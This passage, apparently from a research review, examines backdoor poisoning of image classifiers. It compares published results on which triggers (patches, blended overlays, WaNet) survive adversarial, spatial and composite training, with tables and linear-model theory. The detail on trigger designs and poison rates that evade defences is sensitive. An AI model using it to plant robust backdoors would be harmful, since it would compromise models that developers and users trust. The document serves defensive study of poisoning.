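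The input-aware attack and SSBA both give each image its own trigger, but only the input-aware trigger survived adversarial training. A patch's survival therefore does not depend on its looking the same in every image. The strength of the change to individual pixels, which is high for the input-aware attack and low for SSBA, fits the results better.

These figures show that adversarial training failed to remove the patches, not that it made them more dangerous. In a separate test with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger found that BadNets and Trojan already worked every time at a poison rate of 1%.

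A developer could not have told from clean accuracy which networks contained a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it was 83.5% when the training data contained no poison and between 81.8% and 84.7% under the seven attacks. Robust accuracy was also similar, at 45.3% without poison and 46.3% with BadNets in the data, even though the BadNets network gave the attacker's label whenever the patch appeared.

### How the budget and the poison rate change the result

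Zhao and Wressnegger also trained CIFAR-10 networks with budgets from 0 to 12/255 against four of the attacks. Blended and WaNet began to lose effectiveness at 2/255. At 8/255, adversarial training had suppressed both, but BadNets and Trojan still worked. A very small budget therefore gives little protection at a poison rate of 10%, even against triggers that larger budgets suppress.

Zhao and Wressnegger then kept the budget at 8/255 and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 10%. Success rates fell as the attacker poisoned fewer images. They conclude that adversarial training works even against patches when the attacker has poisoned only a tiny part of the data.

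That conclusion is limited because all four attacks in the test used false labels, and patches on correctly labelled images have survived at similarly low poison rates. Weng and colleagues' sticker still worked on most CIFAR-10 images at a poison rate of 1%. Gao and colleagues' checkerboard worked every time at 12/255 with 0.5% of the images poisoned. In Zhao and Wressnegger's own table, the label-consistent attack on Tiny-ImageNet altered one class out of 200, or about 0.5% of the data, and succeeded 97.7% of the time.

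The labels may explain the difference. To learn from a patched truck labelled "bird", the network has to let the patch override the rest of the image, and a handful of such examples may not be enough to teach it this under adversarial training. There is no such conflict when the patched image really is a bird. This explanation also fits the MNIST experiment in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, where PGD training blocked a trigger planted in mislabelled images.

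Soremekun and colleagues, however, found that mislabelled squares survived adversarial training at a poison rate of just 1%. Their datasets, networks and patterns differed from those of Zhao and Wressnegger, so how low the poison rate must be before a mislabelled patch stops working probably depends on the rest of the setup. These results therefore don't establish 1%, or any other single figure, as a safe level of contamination.

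### A disagreement about large budgets

The checkerboard trigger almost entirely failed at a budget of 16/255, which conflicts with an earlier result. Gao and colleagues call Weng and colleagues' findings incomplete because they "ignored the effects of perturbation budgets". But Weng and colleagues' supplement includes a CIFAR-10 network trained at a budget of 16/255, and the sticker worked on 100% of images. Both teams used a 3 × 3 patch on correctly labelled images and an $L_\infty$ perturbation set.

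| | Weng and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 5% (2,500 images) | 0.5% (250 images) |
| Share of the target class poisoned | One half | One twentieth |
| Network | ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 |
| Clean accuracy at 16/255 | 62.8% | About 70% |
| Attack success rate at 16/255 | 100% | Close to 0% |

The tenfold difference in poison rate is an obvious possible explanation for the disagreement, since Weng and colleagues' backdoor grew weaker when they poisoned fewer images at a budget of 8/255. However, Gao and colleagues reached a 100% success rate at 12/255 with 250 poisoned images. The poison rate can explain the disagreement only if that number was ample at 12/255 but ineffective at the next budget.

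The ResNet-32 used here has more layers than a standard ResNet-18, but only 16 to 64 filters in each, compared with 64 to 512. The ResNet-18 has roughly twenty times as many weights. The wider network in the supplement by Weng and colleagues does not help with this comparison, because they trained it at 8/255 and it was still much smaller than a ResNet-18.

Their other results suggest that the choice of network can matter a great deal. With ordinary training, 500 stickered images had far less effect on the ResNet-32 than 250 had on the network they used for certified training. The second network also suggests that stricter training does not always remove a patch. After certified training, its backdoor worked every time, although the attacker had poisoned the same number of images as in Gao and colleagues' experiment and clean accuracy had fallen even further.

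Certified training is a different procedure from PGD training, so this does not settle the question. Neither team varied the poison rate at a PGD budget of 16/255. Weng and colleagues varied it at 8/255, and Gao and colleagues varied it with spatial and composite training. The patch patterns and training details also differed, and the cause of the disagreement remains unexplained.

The collapse at 16/255 is of limited use to a defender. It appeared at the last budget Gao and colleagues tested, where clean accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points. Spatial training gave the same protection against the checkerboard with a loss of about 10 points.

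### Would random noise do as well?

Adding random noise takes far less computation than searching for the worst change to each image, so Gao and colleagues tested whether it could replace that search. They used random spatial transformations against the checkerboard and Gaussian noise on the pixel values against Blended. The fairest comparison is between networks with similar clean accuracy.

| Trigger and training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
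|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, spatial adversarial training | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Checkerboard, random transformations (0.1) | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Checkerboard, random transformations (0.15) | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Blended, $L_\infty$ adversarial training at 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended, random noise (0.1) | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended, random noise (0.2) | 79.38% | 12.53% |

At the same clean accuracy as adversarial training, random noise left roughly half of the triggered images under the attacker's control. Heavier noise removed more of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy further, and it never quite matched adversarial training. With the checkerboard trigger, raising the noise level to 0.2 reduced clean accuracy to 63.92% and brought the attack success rate back up to 14.23%.

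The journal version repeats the Blended test with a different kind of noise, which randomly moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget. With a budget of 16/255, clean accuracy was about 87% and the backdoor still worked on 30.96% of images. With adversarial changes a quarter of that size, clean accuracy was the same but the backdoor worked on less than 5% of images, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

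Gao and colleagues also tried two popular ways of altering training images, mixup and CutMix. Mixup averages two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Earlier work had suggested that both can weaken backdoors. They weakened the clean-label checkerboard but did poorly against the version with false labels.

A small amount of randomness turned out to be useful in combination with adversarial training. In place of a purely adversarial change $u$, Gao and colleagues used a weighted mix of $u$ and a random change $v$:

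$$x' = x + \beta u + (1-\beta)\,v$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, clean accuracy rose by one or two percentage points and the backdoor's success rate barely changed. With $\beta = 0.6$, the defence stopped working in most cases.

### Composite adversarial training

A defender usually doesn't know what trigger an attacker has used, or whether there is one. $L_\infty$ training leaves the network vulnerable to patches, and spatial training leaves it vulnerable to blended patterns. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two in a method they called composite adversarial training.

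For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the version in the journal article works as follows:

1. Search for the small spatial transformation that raises the loss most, and apply it to the image.
2. Starting from the transformed image, search for the small change in pixel values that raises the loss most, and add it.
3. Update the network's weights using the resulting image and the label in the dataset.

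Let $T(x,w)$ be the image after a transformation with parameters $w$, and let $\gamma$ be the parameters that leave every pixel where it was. The two searches are then

$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{\|w-\gamma\|_\infty \le \epsilon_s} L(\theta, T(x,w), y), \qquad \delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_l} L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)$$

where $x'$ is the transformed image from step 1, and $\epsilon_s$ and $\epsilon_l$ are the spatial and pixel-value budgets. The journal version also mixes some randomness into both changes, with $\beta = 0.8$.

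In the preprint, Gao and colleagues used small budgets, 2/255 for pixel values and 0.025 for the spatial transformation. They tested seven triggers: three small patches with false labels, the label-consistent attack, Blended with a Hello Kitty picture, Blended with a random pattern, and WaNet. Poison rates on CIFAR-10 were 1% for the patches and 5% for the others.

| Dataset | Training | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success rate | Highest attack success rate |
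|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.41% | 97.24% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Composite | 81.60% | 2.44% | 5.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.89% | 97.85% | 99.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Composite | 56.18% | 5.46% | 22.88% |

With adversarial training, no trigger worked on more than 6% of CIFAR-10 images. However, accuracy on clean images fell by 12.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 19.7 points on CIFAR-100, where the network misclassified more than 40% of them. On both datasets, adversarial training was least effective against Blended with the random pattern. This trigger still worked on 22.88% of CIFAR-100 images, while anti-backdoor learning, a defence that tries to identify and unlearn poisoned images during training, reduced that to 0.08%.

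Both parts of the combination are necessary. At these budgets, $L_\infty$ training alone did not stop BadNets, and spatial training alone left Blended at about 80%. Replacing the $L_\infty$ part with $L_2$ or perceptual training worked about as well. Combining $L_\infty$ with perceptual training, without the spatial part, failed against BadNets and the label-consistent attack. Of the four perturbation sets, only the spatial one reliably suppressed patch triggers.

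Composite training also did well compared with four other defences. Its nearest rival on CIFAR-10 was neural attention distillation, which repairs a finished network using some clean data. Distillation left an average attack success rate of 7.77% and kept clean accuracy at 88.20%. A developer with trustworthy clean images might well prefer it, since its clean accuracy was nearly seven points higher than composite training's, though its attack success rate was also five points higher. The case for composite training is stronger on CIFAR-100, where distillation left an average attack success rate of 20.80%.

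Anti-backdoor learning did poorly in Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, leaving an average attack success rate of 61.16%, and 94.28% against the 3 × 3 checkerboard. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran the same defence against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 0.37%. They had poisoned 10% of the images instead of 1%, and Gao and colleagues had also changed one of the defence's settings. The defence depends on the network learning poisoned images faster than clean ones, and Zhao and Wressnegger observed that this head start is clear at 10% but disappears at 1%. Gao and colleagues' ranking of the defences therefore applies to low poison rates.

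Composite training becomes less effective at high poison rates. For the journal version, Gao and colleagues raised the budgets to 4/255 and 0.05 and added the Trojan and SIN triggers. Almost every attack success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed below 10%. The exception was SIN, though composite training reduced its success rate considerably. When they raised the poison rate of BadNets to 5% or 10%, composite training left the backdoor much weaker than ordinary training did, but did not remove it.

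Gao and colleagues report clean accuracy and attack success but not robust accuracy, so their tables do not show how well a network trained with such small budgets resists adversarial examples. Composite training runs two searches for every image, and Zhao and Wressnegger object to the computation this takes.

### Recent evidence and vision transformers

Later researchers have mostly treated the weakness against strong triggers as settled. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) left defences based on noise or perturbations out of their experiments. They judged from earlier work, without new measurements, that these defences typically stop only weak triggers and do poorly against strong ones.

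Guo and colleagues call a backdoor strong if it has a large trigger or a high poison rate. The poison rate fits the evidence above, but trigger size does not. A nine-pixel patch survived $L_\infty$ training that removed a Hello Kitty trigger covering the entire image, and in Weng and colleagues' experiments even a single-pixel trigger worked better after adversarial training than before. How much the trigger changes each pixel seems to matter more than how many pixels it covers.

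Grond, the attack from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), is also an exception to that pattern. Its trigger survived adversarial training even though it is a faint adversarial perturbation, which the results for Blended and WaNet suggest should be easy to suppress. A faint trigger can apparently survive if the attacker builds it from features that the network already uses.

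Gao and colleagues, Weng and colleagues, and Zhao and Wressnegger took all their measurements on convolutional networks, which analyse an image with small filters that slide across it. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into square tiles and compare the tiles with one another. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), citing results from the public benchmark BackdoorBench, reports that backdoor defences which work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on vision transformers. That finding covers backdoor defences as a group and gives no success rate for adversarial training, but it is a reason not to assume that the figures from convolutional networks apply to vision transformers. For example, spatial training removed patch triggers from a ResNet-18 with very small shifts, and a network that processes the image in tiles may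 respond to such shifts quite differently.

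## Why does robust training strengthen some triggers and weaken others?

Adversarial training with the usual budget of 8/255 can make a small sticker a better trigger and make a faint overlay on the same photographs nearly useless. The most common explanation is that this training discourages the network from relying on patterns that a small change to the pixels can reverse. Many of the natural patterns that distinguish birds from trucks are that faint, so they lose influence, and the overlay loses influence for the same reason. A high-contrast sticker survives small changes, so it becomes one of the most reliable patterns left.

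This explanation fits most of the results on stickers. But a simple calculation suggests that faint overlays should keep more influence than they do in the experiments, so something else must also weaken them.

### Robust and non-robust features

The explanation builds on a theory of why adversarial examples exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

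$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives the worst change in the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on unmodified inputs, but an allowed perturbation can make it favor a wrong label. Ordinary training can rely on both robust and non-robust features because both lower the loss. Adversarial training uses the worst perturbations it finds, so relying on non-robust features raises the loss. Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation set. For example, a pattern can survive small changes in pixel values but fail when pixels move.

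Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from CIFAR-10 to show that networks use non-robust features. To make each image in one set, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same response as an original image $x$ in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. The resulting image kept the features of $x$ that the robust network used and few others. A new network trained normally on these images had good accuracy on both clean and adversarially perturbed test images. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead of the robust one, the new network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

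In another experiment, they added a small adversarial perturbation to each image so that an ordinary network would mistake it for another class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, every label in the new dataset looked wrong. When they picked the new classes at random, a network trained on this dataset still classified 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 43.7% when they replaced each class with a fixed other class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong label.

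The relabelled dataset resembles a dirty-label attack with an extremely faint trigger. Networks given ordinary training learned the faint signal even though everything a person could see in the picture contradicted the label. This helps explain why faint triggers work so well on ordinary networks, and why a method that penalises reliance on faint signals might remove them.

Some researchers dispute how far the theory reaches. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features do not yield good representations when a network learns from them alone, as they should if they were as useful as natural features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks can learn from non-robust features but argues that some adversarial examples do not use them. It calls these examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of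 weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for. The explanation of backdoors requires only that adversarial training makes the network give up some natural evidence it would otherwise have used. The fall in clean accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training suggests that it does.

### From fragile features to stronger triggers

Weng and colleagues applied this theory to their results. A network that can no longer rely on fragile patterns depends more on robust ones, and a sticker that appears only on images of one class is a robust pattern that strongly predicts that class.

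Their direct evidence is a set of saliency maps, which show how strongly a small change at each pixel would alter the network's prediction. They compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ImageNet network on one clean and one poisoned image. The adversarially trained network's maps more closely followed the parts of the picture that people would consider important.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Weng and colleagues' paper objected that the explanation was "only based on an image example" and asked for a more formal analysis, even one limited to linear models. The objection is fair. The maps suggest that the two networks relied on different parts of the picture, but they do not show that the sticker gained influence because natural features lost it. Testing that would require removing fragile features by some other means and checking whether the sticker then worked better.

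Researchers could use the datasets of Ilyas and colleagues to test whether the loss of fragile natural features is what helps the attacker. They could add stickers to the version that contains mainly robust features and train a model on it without adversarial training. If the explanation is right, the stickers should work better there than on the original photographs.

Weng and colleagues' colour-channel trigger, which sets blue values to zero, looks like a counterexample. They describe it as non-robust from a human perspective, but it became more effective after adversarial training. They conclude that an attacker does not need a robust trigger to plant a backdoor in a robust network.

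A trigger that is hard to see can still be robust to the perturbations used in training. If a pixel has a blue value of 128, setting it to zero changes it by 16 times the budget of 8, so no perturbation in the set can undo the change. The channel trigger is therefore robust on most photographs, and its gain under robust training supports the explanation. It changes little in images that have hardly any blue, which may be one reason it remained less reliable than the sticker.

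### A linear illustration

A small linear model shows how this could work. It is only an illustration, since deep networks are far from linear. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and let the model add up features $x_j$ with positive weights $w_j$, predicting "bird" if the sum is positive. Each feature has the value $a_j$ on birds and $-a_j$ on everything else. Under $L_\infty$ training, the search can shift every feature by up to $\epsilon$ against the correct label, so on a bird the worst-case contribution of feature $j$ is

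$$\min_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon} w_j\,(a_j+\delta_j) = w_j\,(a_j-\epsilon)$$

The same holds, with signs reversed, for the other images. A larger weight lowers the training loss if $a_j$ exceeds $\epsilon$ and raises it otherwise. At a budget of 8/255, $\epsilon$ is about 0.031.

| Feature | Size $a$ | $a-\epsilon$ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that turns black pixels white | 1 | 0.969 | 97% |
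| Blended pattern at opacity 0.1, where it changes pixels most | 0.1 | 0.069 | 69% |
| Faint natural feature | 0.02 | −0.011 | None |

If there are 100 such natural features, each with a weight of 1, together they contribute 2 in ordinary training, twice as much as the patch. In the worst case under adversarial training, they contribute −1.14, so the model does better without them, while the patch's contribution barely falls. Stronger natural features would also remain useful, which is why adversarially trained networks still recognise most birds.

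Research on the related problem of spurious features supports this part of the argument. These features, such as the background of a photograph, correlate with the label without determining it. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that $L_\infty$ training made their linear model rely more on spurious features only when these were larger in scale than the features that determined the label. A high-contrast trigger among faint natural features meets that condition. They also found that twenty adversarially trained image classifiers relied more on backgrounds than ordinary classifiers did.

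The parallel with backdoors is loose, because every photograph has a background but few training images have a trigger. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) also reports an exception, in which $L_\infty$ perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature that correlates only moderately with the label. They can do so even under an extreme correlation if the genuine features are easy to learn. Scale alone therefore does not determine whether adversarial training increases or reduces reliance on a spurious feature.

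### Why faint overlays lose more than the illustration predicts

According to the table, a blended pattern should keep as much as 69% of its value at a budget of 8/255 and 84% at 4/255, the budget at which Gao and colleagues found that adversarial training almost eliminated the Blended attack. A feature that keeps this much of its value should still be worth learning.

The illustration doesn't account for the rarity of triggers, which appear in only a fraction $p$ of images, while natural features appear in all of them. The search can still alter the trigger's pixels in images without the trigger. If the network treats a faint overlay as a sign of "bird", the search can add a weak copy of that overlay to a clean photograph of a truck. The label is still "truck", so the loss rises, and training reduces the weight on the overlay.

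With the simplest possible loss, minus the label times the score, a weight on the trigger earns $a$ on a share $p$ of the images and costs $\epsilon$ on all of them. Training then favours the trigger only if

$$p\,a - \epsilon > 0$$

At a poison rate of 10%, the formula gives 0.1 − 0.031 = 0.069 for a patch of size 1 and 0.01 − 0.031 = −0.021 for an overlay of size 0.1. Only the patch should survive, as Zhao and Wressnegger found at that poison rate and budget. The formula also agrees with their finding that mislabelled patches became weaker when they poisoned fewer images.

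However, this version overstates the penalty for relying on a trigger. At a poison rate of 1%, it would rule out even a patch of size 1, but Weng and colleagues' sticker still worked on most CIFAR-10 images at that rate. The simple loss treats every image alike, however confidently the model classifies it. In the losses people use in practice, a confidently classified truck contributes little, and a slight shift towards "bird" adds almost nothing to the loss. The true penalty probably lies between those in the two versions.

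A trigger's success also depends on how strongly the rest of the image supports the true label. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a modest change in the trigger's influence can reverse the prediction. Suppose the robust features of a truck contribute 0.8 towards "truck" and the overlay contributes 1.0 towards "bird". If the overlay loses 31% of its influence, it contributes only 0.69, and the classifier predicts "truck". If this happens on nearly every image, the attack success rate falls from almost 100% to almost zero, even though the trigger keeps most of its influence.

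### Size is not enough

The illustration works less well for $L_2$ training, which limits the total size of a change. On a uniformly mid-grey image, a black-and-white 3 × 3 patch changes 27 colour values by 0.5 each, which gives an $L_2$ size of $0.5\sqrt{27}\approx 2.6$. A black-and-white pattern blended over the whole image at an opacity of 0.1 changes 3,072 values by 0.05 each, which gives $0.05\sqrt{3072}\approx 2.8$. The two triggers are about the same size, so an $L_2$ budget of 128/255, or about 0.5, would remove roughly a fifth of each.

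In Gao and colleagues' experiments, $L_2$ training at that budget nearly eliminated the Blended attack, but the patch triggers still worked. The patched images had correct labels and the blended ones did not, but this cannot fully explain the result, because Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay saw a similar difference under $L_2$ training when images with either kind of trigger had false labels.

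Two theoretical results suggest that a trigger's direction, meaning the particular combination of pixel changes it makes, matters as well as its size. Photographs vary a lot along some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little along others.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed dirty-label backdoors in linear models after ordinary training. For a given size, the most effective trigger lay in the direction along which the data varied least, because the classifier had little natural signal there to resist it. They also found that the attacker can make the trigger in the training data too strong. For the squared loss, the weight that the model learns to put on the trigger is approximately

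$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\,\alpha}{B + C\,\alpha^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength during training and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the poison rate. The weight rises at first, peaks and then declines. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, and a weaker copy of the trigger at test time then has little effect. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes behaved in the same way. So a larger $a$ does not always help the attacker even without adversarial training.

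The other result comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who worked out what $L_2$ adversarial training does when each of two classes follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The model still learns the correct average for each class, but it behaves as if the data varied more than they do. Along a direction with true variance $s$, the variance it learns is

$$s_r = \frac{s}{2} + c + \sqrt{c\,s + \frac{s^2}{4}}$$

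where $c$ grows with the budget. The weight on a direction is inversely proportional to this variance. With $c=0.1$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, and the weight falls by 16%. A variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137, and the weight falls by 93%.

The two results suggest that adversarial training weakens the network's response most along the directions that most help an attacker in ordinary training. This could explain why a faint overlay works on almost every image in an ordinary network but on hardly any in an adversarially trained one. It does not explain why patches survive, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so a small checkerboard also lies in a direction of low variance. Flynn and colleagues' theory does not cover adversarial training, and linear theory cannot describe a network that responds to a patch in one place and ignores the same pixel values elsewhere.

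A useful experiment would compare triggers that have the same $L_2$ size but differ in direction and in how many pixels they cover. Training networks on each trigger with and without adversarial training would show which property determines whether adversarial training strengthens or weakens a trigger.

Trigger size also doesn't explain why Grond, the attack in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, survived adversarial training with a faint trigger. If the feature explanation is right, that trigger must contain robust features. An attacker could test this by computing one version of the trigger with an ordinary network and another with a robust one. The version from the robust network should survive adversarial training better.

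### Adversarial training keeps the attacker's label

Adversarial training may also strengthen a backdoor because it changes the training images but never their labels. Given a patched image of a truck labelled "bird", the training algorithm searches for the small change that makes the network least likely to predict "bird", then adjusts the weights so that the network predicts "bird" anyway. Repeating this with new changes teaches the network to give the attacker's label to images close to the patched one, including many that the attacker never made.

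If this mechanism matters, adversarial training should make a backdoor harder to disturb, and Zhao and Wressnegger found signs that it does. In their networks without adversarial training, small adversarial changes easily altered the predictions for poisoned images with whole-image triggers but seldom did so for images with BadNets or Trojan patches, even with more attack steps. Adversarial training could make the patched images even more resistant.

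Part of this resistance exists without adversarial training. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that ordinary training on poisoned data also leaves a region in which triggers other than the original one activate the backdoor. Adversarial training may enlarge that region, but the enlargement is hard to measure because, as the paper points out, an adversarial change that produces the target label may be unrelated to the backdoor.

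Label preservation alone cannot explain why adversarial training suppresses some triggers, because the algorithm keeps the attacker's label on Blended images too. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran adversarial training on data containing Blended images, the loss on those images stayed high for all 100 epochs, and the network did not learn to predict the attacker's label.

A sufficiently flexible network could have met this demand. Under $L_\infty$ training, the neighbourhoods of a clean truck image and its triggered copy overlap only if no pixel value differs by more than twice the budget. At a budget of 4/255, that limit is 8/255, well below the largest change that the blended pattern can make. If some pixels change by more than the limit, the network could classify every image in one neighbourhood as "truck" and every image in the other as "bird". In practice, the blended pattern was apparently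 too weak a signal for the network to learn this distinction.

Accounting for clean-label attacks also requires the feature explanation. The network can correctly classify a patched bird and slightly altered versions of it without learning the patch, but the patch becomes more useful when other evidence for "bird" stops being reliable.

A researcher who knows which images are poisoned could separate the two mechanisms by running adversarial training twice. The first run would perturb only the clean images, which stops the network from relying on fragile natural features but leaves the patched images unchanged. The second would perturb only the patched images, which teaches the network to give the attacker's label to nearby images too but lets it keep using fragile features elsewhere. If the sticker becomes more effective mainly in the first run, the feature explanation is right. If it does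 so mainly in the second, label preservation matters more. Standard adversarial training perturbs both clean and patched images, so Weng and colleagues' results cannot distinguish the two mechanisms.

### Do small shifts destroy the pattern?

More specifically, Gao and colleagues conjecture that spatial training works against patches because small movements of the pixels distort the trigger, so the network cannot learn to associate a stable pattern with the target label. But $L_\infty$ and perceptual perturbations leave the patch's shape intact.

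Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares sideways by half a pixel turns it grey, because each new pixel averages a black one and a white one. A smooth picture such as Hello Kitty looks almost the same after that shift, which is consistent with the Blended attack surviving spatial training. Random transformations were much less effective than adversarial ones at the same clean accuracy, so training seems to need the movements that damage the pattern most, rather than occasional distortion.

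This conjecture fits the feature explanation. A checkerboard is a robust feature under small changes in pixel values but not under small shifts. The conjecture also predicts that spatial training will remove triggers with fine detail and leave coarse ones, whatever their contrast, while $L_\infty$ training will remove low-contrast triggers and leave high-contrast ones.

Gao and colleagues' results do not fully support the prediction. Their composite training, which includes small shifts, was least effective against the Blended attack with a random pattern. Random patterns usually have a lot of fine detail, so shifts should have blurred this one more than the Hello Kitty picture.

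The clearest test would compare a checkerboard trigger with a plain white square of the same size. A half-pixel shift blurs the edges of the square but leaves its centre white. If spatial training removes the checkerboard backdoor but not the square one, distortion of the pattern is the cause. If it removes both, spatial training must work in some other way, perhaps by changing which natural features the network learns.

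### Is the trigger simply the strongest feature?

Another explanation focuses on the backdoor instead of the training method. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nothing in principle separates a trigger from an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures, and the network trained on them became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A defender therefore has to assume some difference between triggers and natural features, and Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

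They define strength by how much one more example helps. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a network's average output on images with the feature $\phi$, such as its margin in favour of the given label, when exactly $k$ training images contain that feature. The strength of the feature is then

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

In one experiment, researchers put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, changed those images' labels to the attacker's label, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The more poisoned images a network was trained on, the more strongly it predicted the attacker's label for images with the square.

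Khaddaj and colleagues then tested the assumption in eight settings, with both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. In seven, estimated strength separated the poisoned images from the clean ones almost perfectly. It did poorly in the eighth, a dirty-label setting with a 5% poison rate. There, they trained on halves of the dataset, each of which already contained about 1,250 poisoned images. Adding another had almost no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. When they trained on random 30% samples instead, the method worked.

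This account explains why a small number of poisoned images can be so effective, but it does not yet predict what adversarial training will do. BadNets and Blended can both work on nearly every image after ordinary training, so both triggers are very strong features. Yet adversarial training at 8/255 keeps one and suppresses the other. On ImageNet, Weng and colleagues' sticker had almost no effect on the ordinary network and became effective only after adversarial training. A feature's strength must therefore depend on the training method as well as the data.

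Weng and colleagues' results at different poison rates are tentative evidence of such a change. On CIFAR-10, 500 stickered images produced a more reliable backdoor under adversarial training than 2,500 did under ordinary training. A proper test would estimate $s_\phi(k)$ under both training methods for the trigger and for several natural features. If the feature explanation is right, the sticker's strength should rise relative to that of fragile natural features, and the overlay's should fall. The test would need low poison rates, because at high ones the measured strength can drop to zero even when the backdoor works perfectly.

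### Is it the smoother gradients?

Earlier work had linked adversarial vulnerability to large input gradients, which adversarial training makes smaller. The reviewer who asked for a formal analysis also asked whether these smaller gradients made the network vulnerable to backdoors.

For small budgets, the two are closely related. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, the largest increase that an $L_\infty$ perturbation can cause is approximately

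$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} g\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

so adversarial training acts much like a penalty on the summed size of the gradient. If smoothness is the cause, any method that reduces input gradients should help the attacker, even if the network never sees an adversarial example in training. Weng and colleagues' experiment with a gradient penalty agrees with this, since the sticker became more effective as the penalty grew.

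Weng and colleagues' other defences had less consistent effects. Without adversarial training, Lipschitz regularisation made the sticker less effective on MNIST but more effective on CIFAR-10. They do not report the size of the input gradients in these networks, so the results neither confirm nor rule out smoothness as the cause.

Smoothness also has trouble explaining the difference between patches and overlays. A patch and an overlay can have the same $L_2$ size, and a network that was simply smoother in the $L_2$ sense would respond less to both, rather than keep responding to one and ignore the other.

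A researcher could test this account by using several methods to train networks with the same average input gradient, then comparing how well a sticker and an overlay work on each. If smoothness is the cause, each trigger should work equally well on all the networks. If a gradient penalty strengthens the sticker but does not weaken the overlay, adversarial training must suppress faint triggers in some other way, such as through the weak copies of the overlay that the search adds to clean images.

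## Is there a mathematical guarantee that robust training defeats poisoning?

Robust training has a mathematical guarantee against small changes to correctly labelled images, and a weaker one for small triggers on mislabelled images. Neither guarantee covers a patch that turns black pixels white, because both require the attacker's changes to stay inside the perturbation set.

### Small changes to correctly labelled images

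*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about delusive attacks, in which the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled training images to lower the model's accuracy on clean images. The theorem compares the ordinary risk, which is the model's average loss on a set of images, with the adversarial risk, which is its average loss after the worst change to each image within the budget. Adversarial training tries to minimise the adversarial risk.

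Suppose the attacker moves each original image $x_i$ by at most $\epsilon$, producing $\hat{x}_i$, and leaves its correct label $y_i$ alone. Then for any network,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, \hat{x}_i+\delta, y_i)$$

The left side is the ordinary risk on the original data, which the defender never sees. The right side is the adversarial risk on the poisoned data. The proof takes four steps:

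1. The distance from $x_i$ to $\hat{x}_i$ is at most $\epsilon$.
2. Distance is the same in both directions, so the original image lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned one.
3. The maximum on the right ranges over every image within $\epsilon$ of $\hat{x}_i$, including $x_i$ itself. It is therefore at least as large as the loss on $x_i$.
4. This is true of every image, so it is true of the average.

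Tao and colleagues state the theorem for probability distributions instead of finite datasets. They measure how far apart two distributions are by the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the smallest $\epsilon$ such that moving each example by at most $\epsilon$ can turn one distribution into the other. They treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, so the theorem applies only if every label stays correct.

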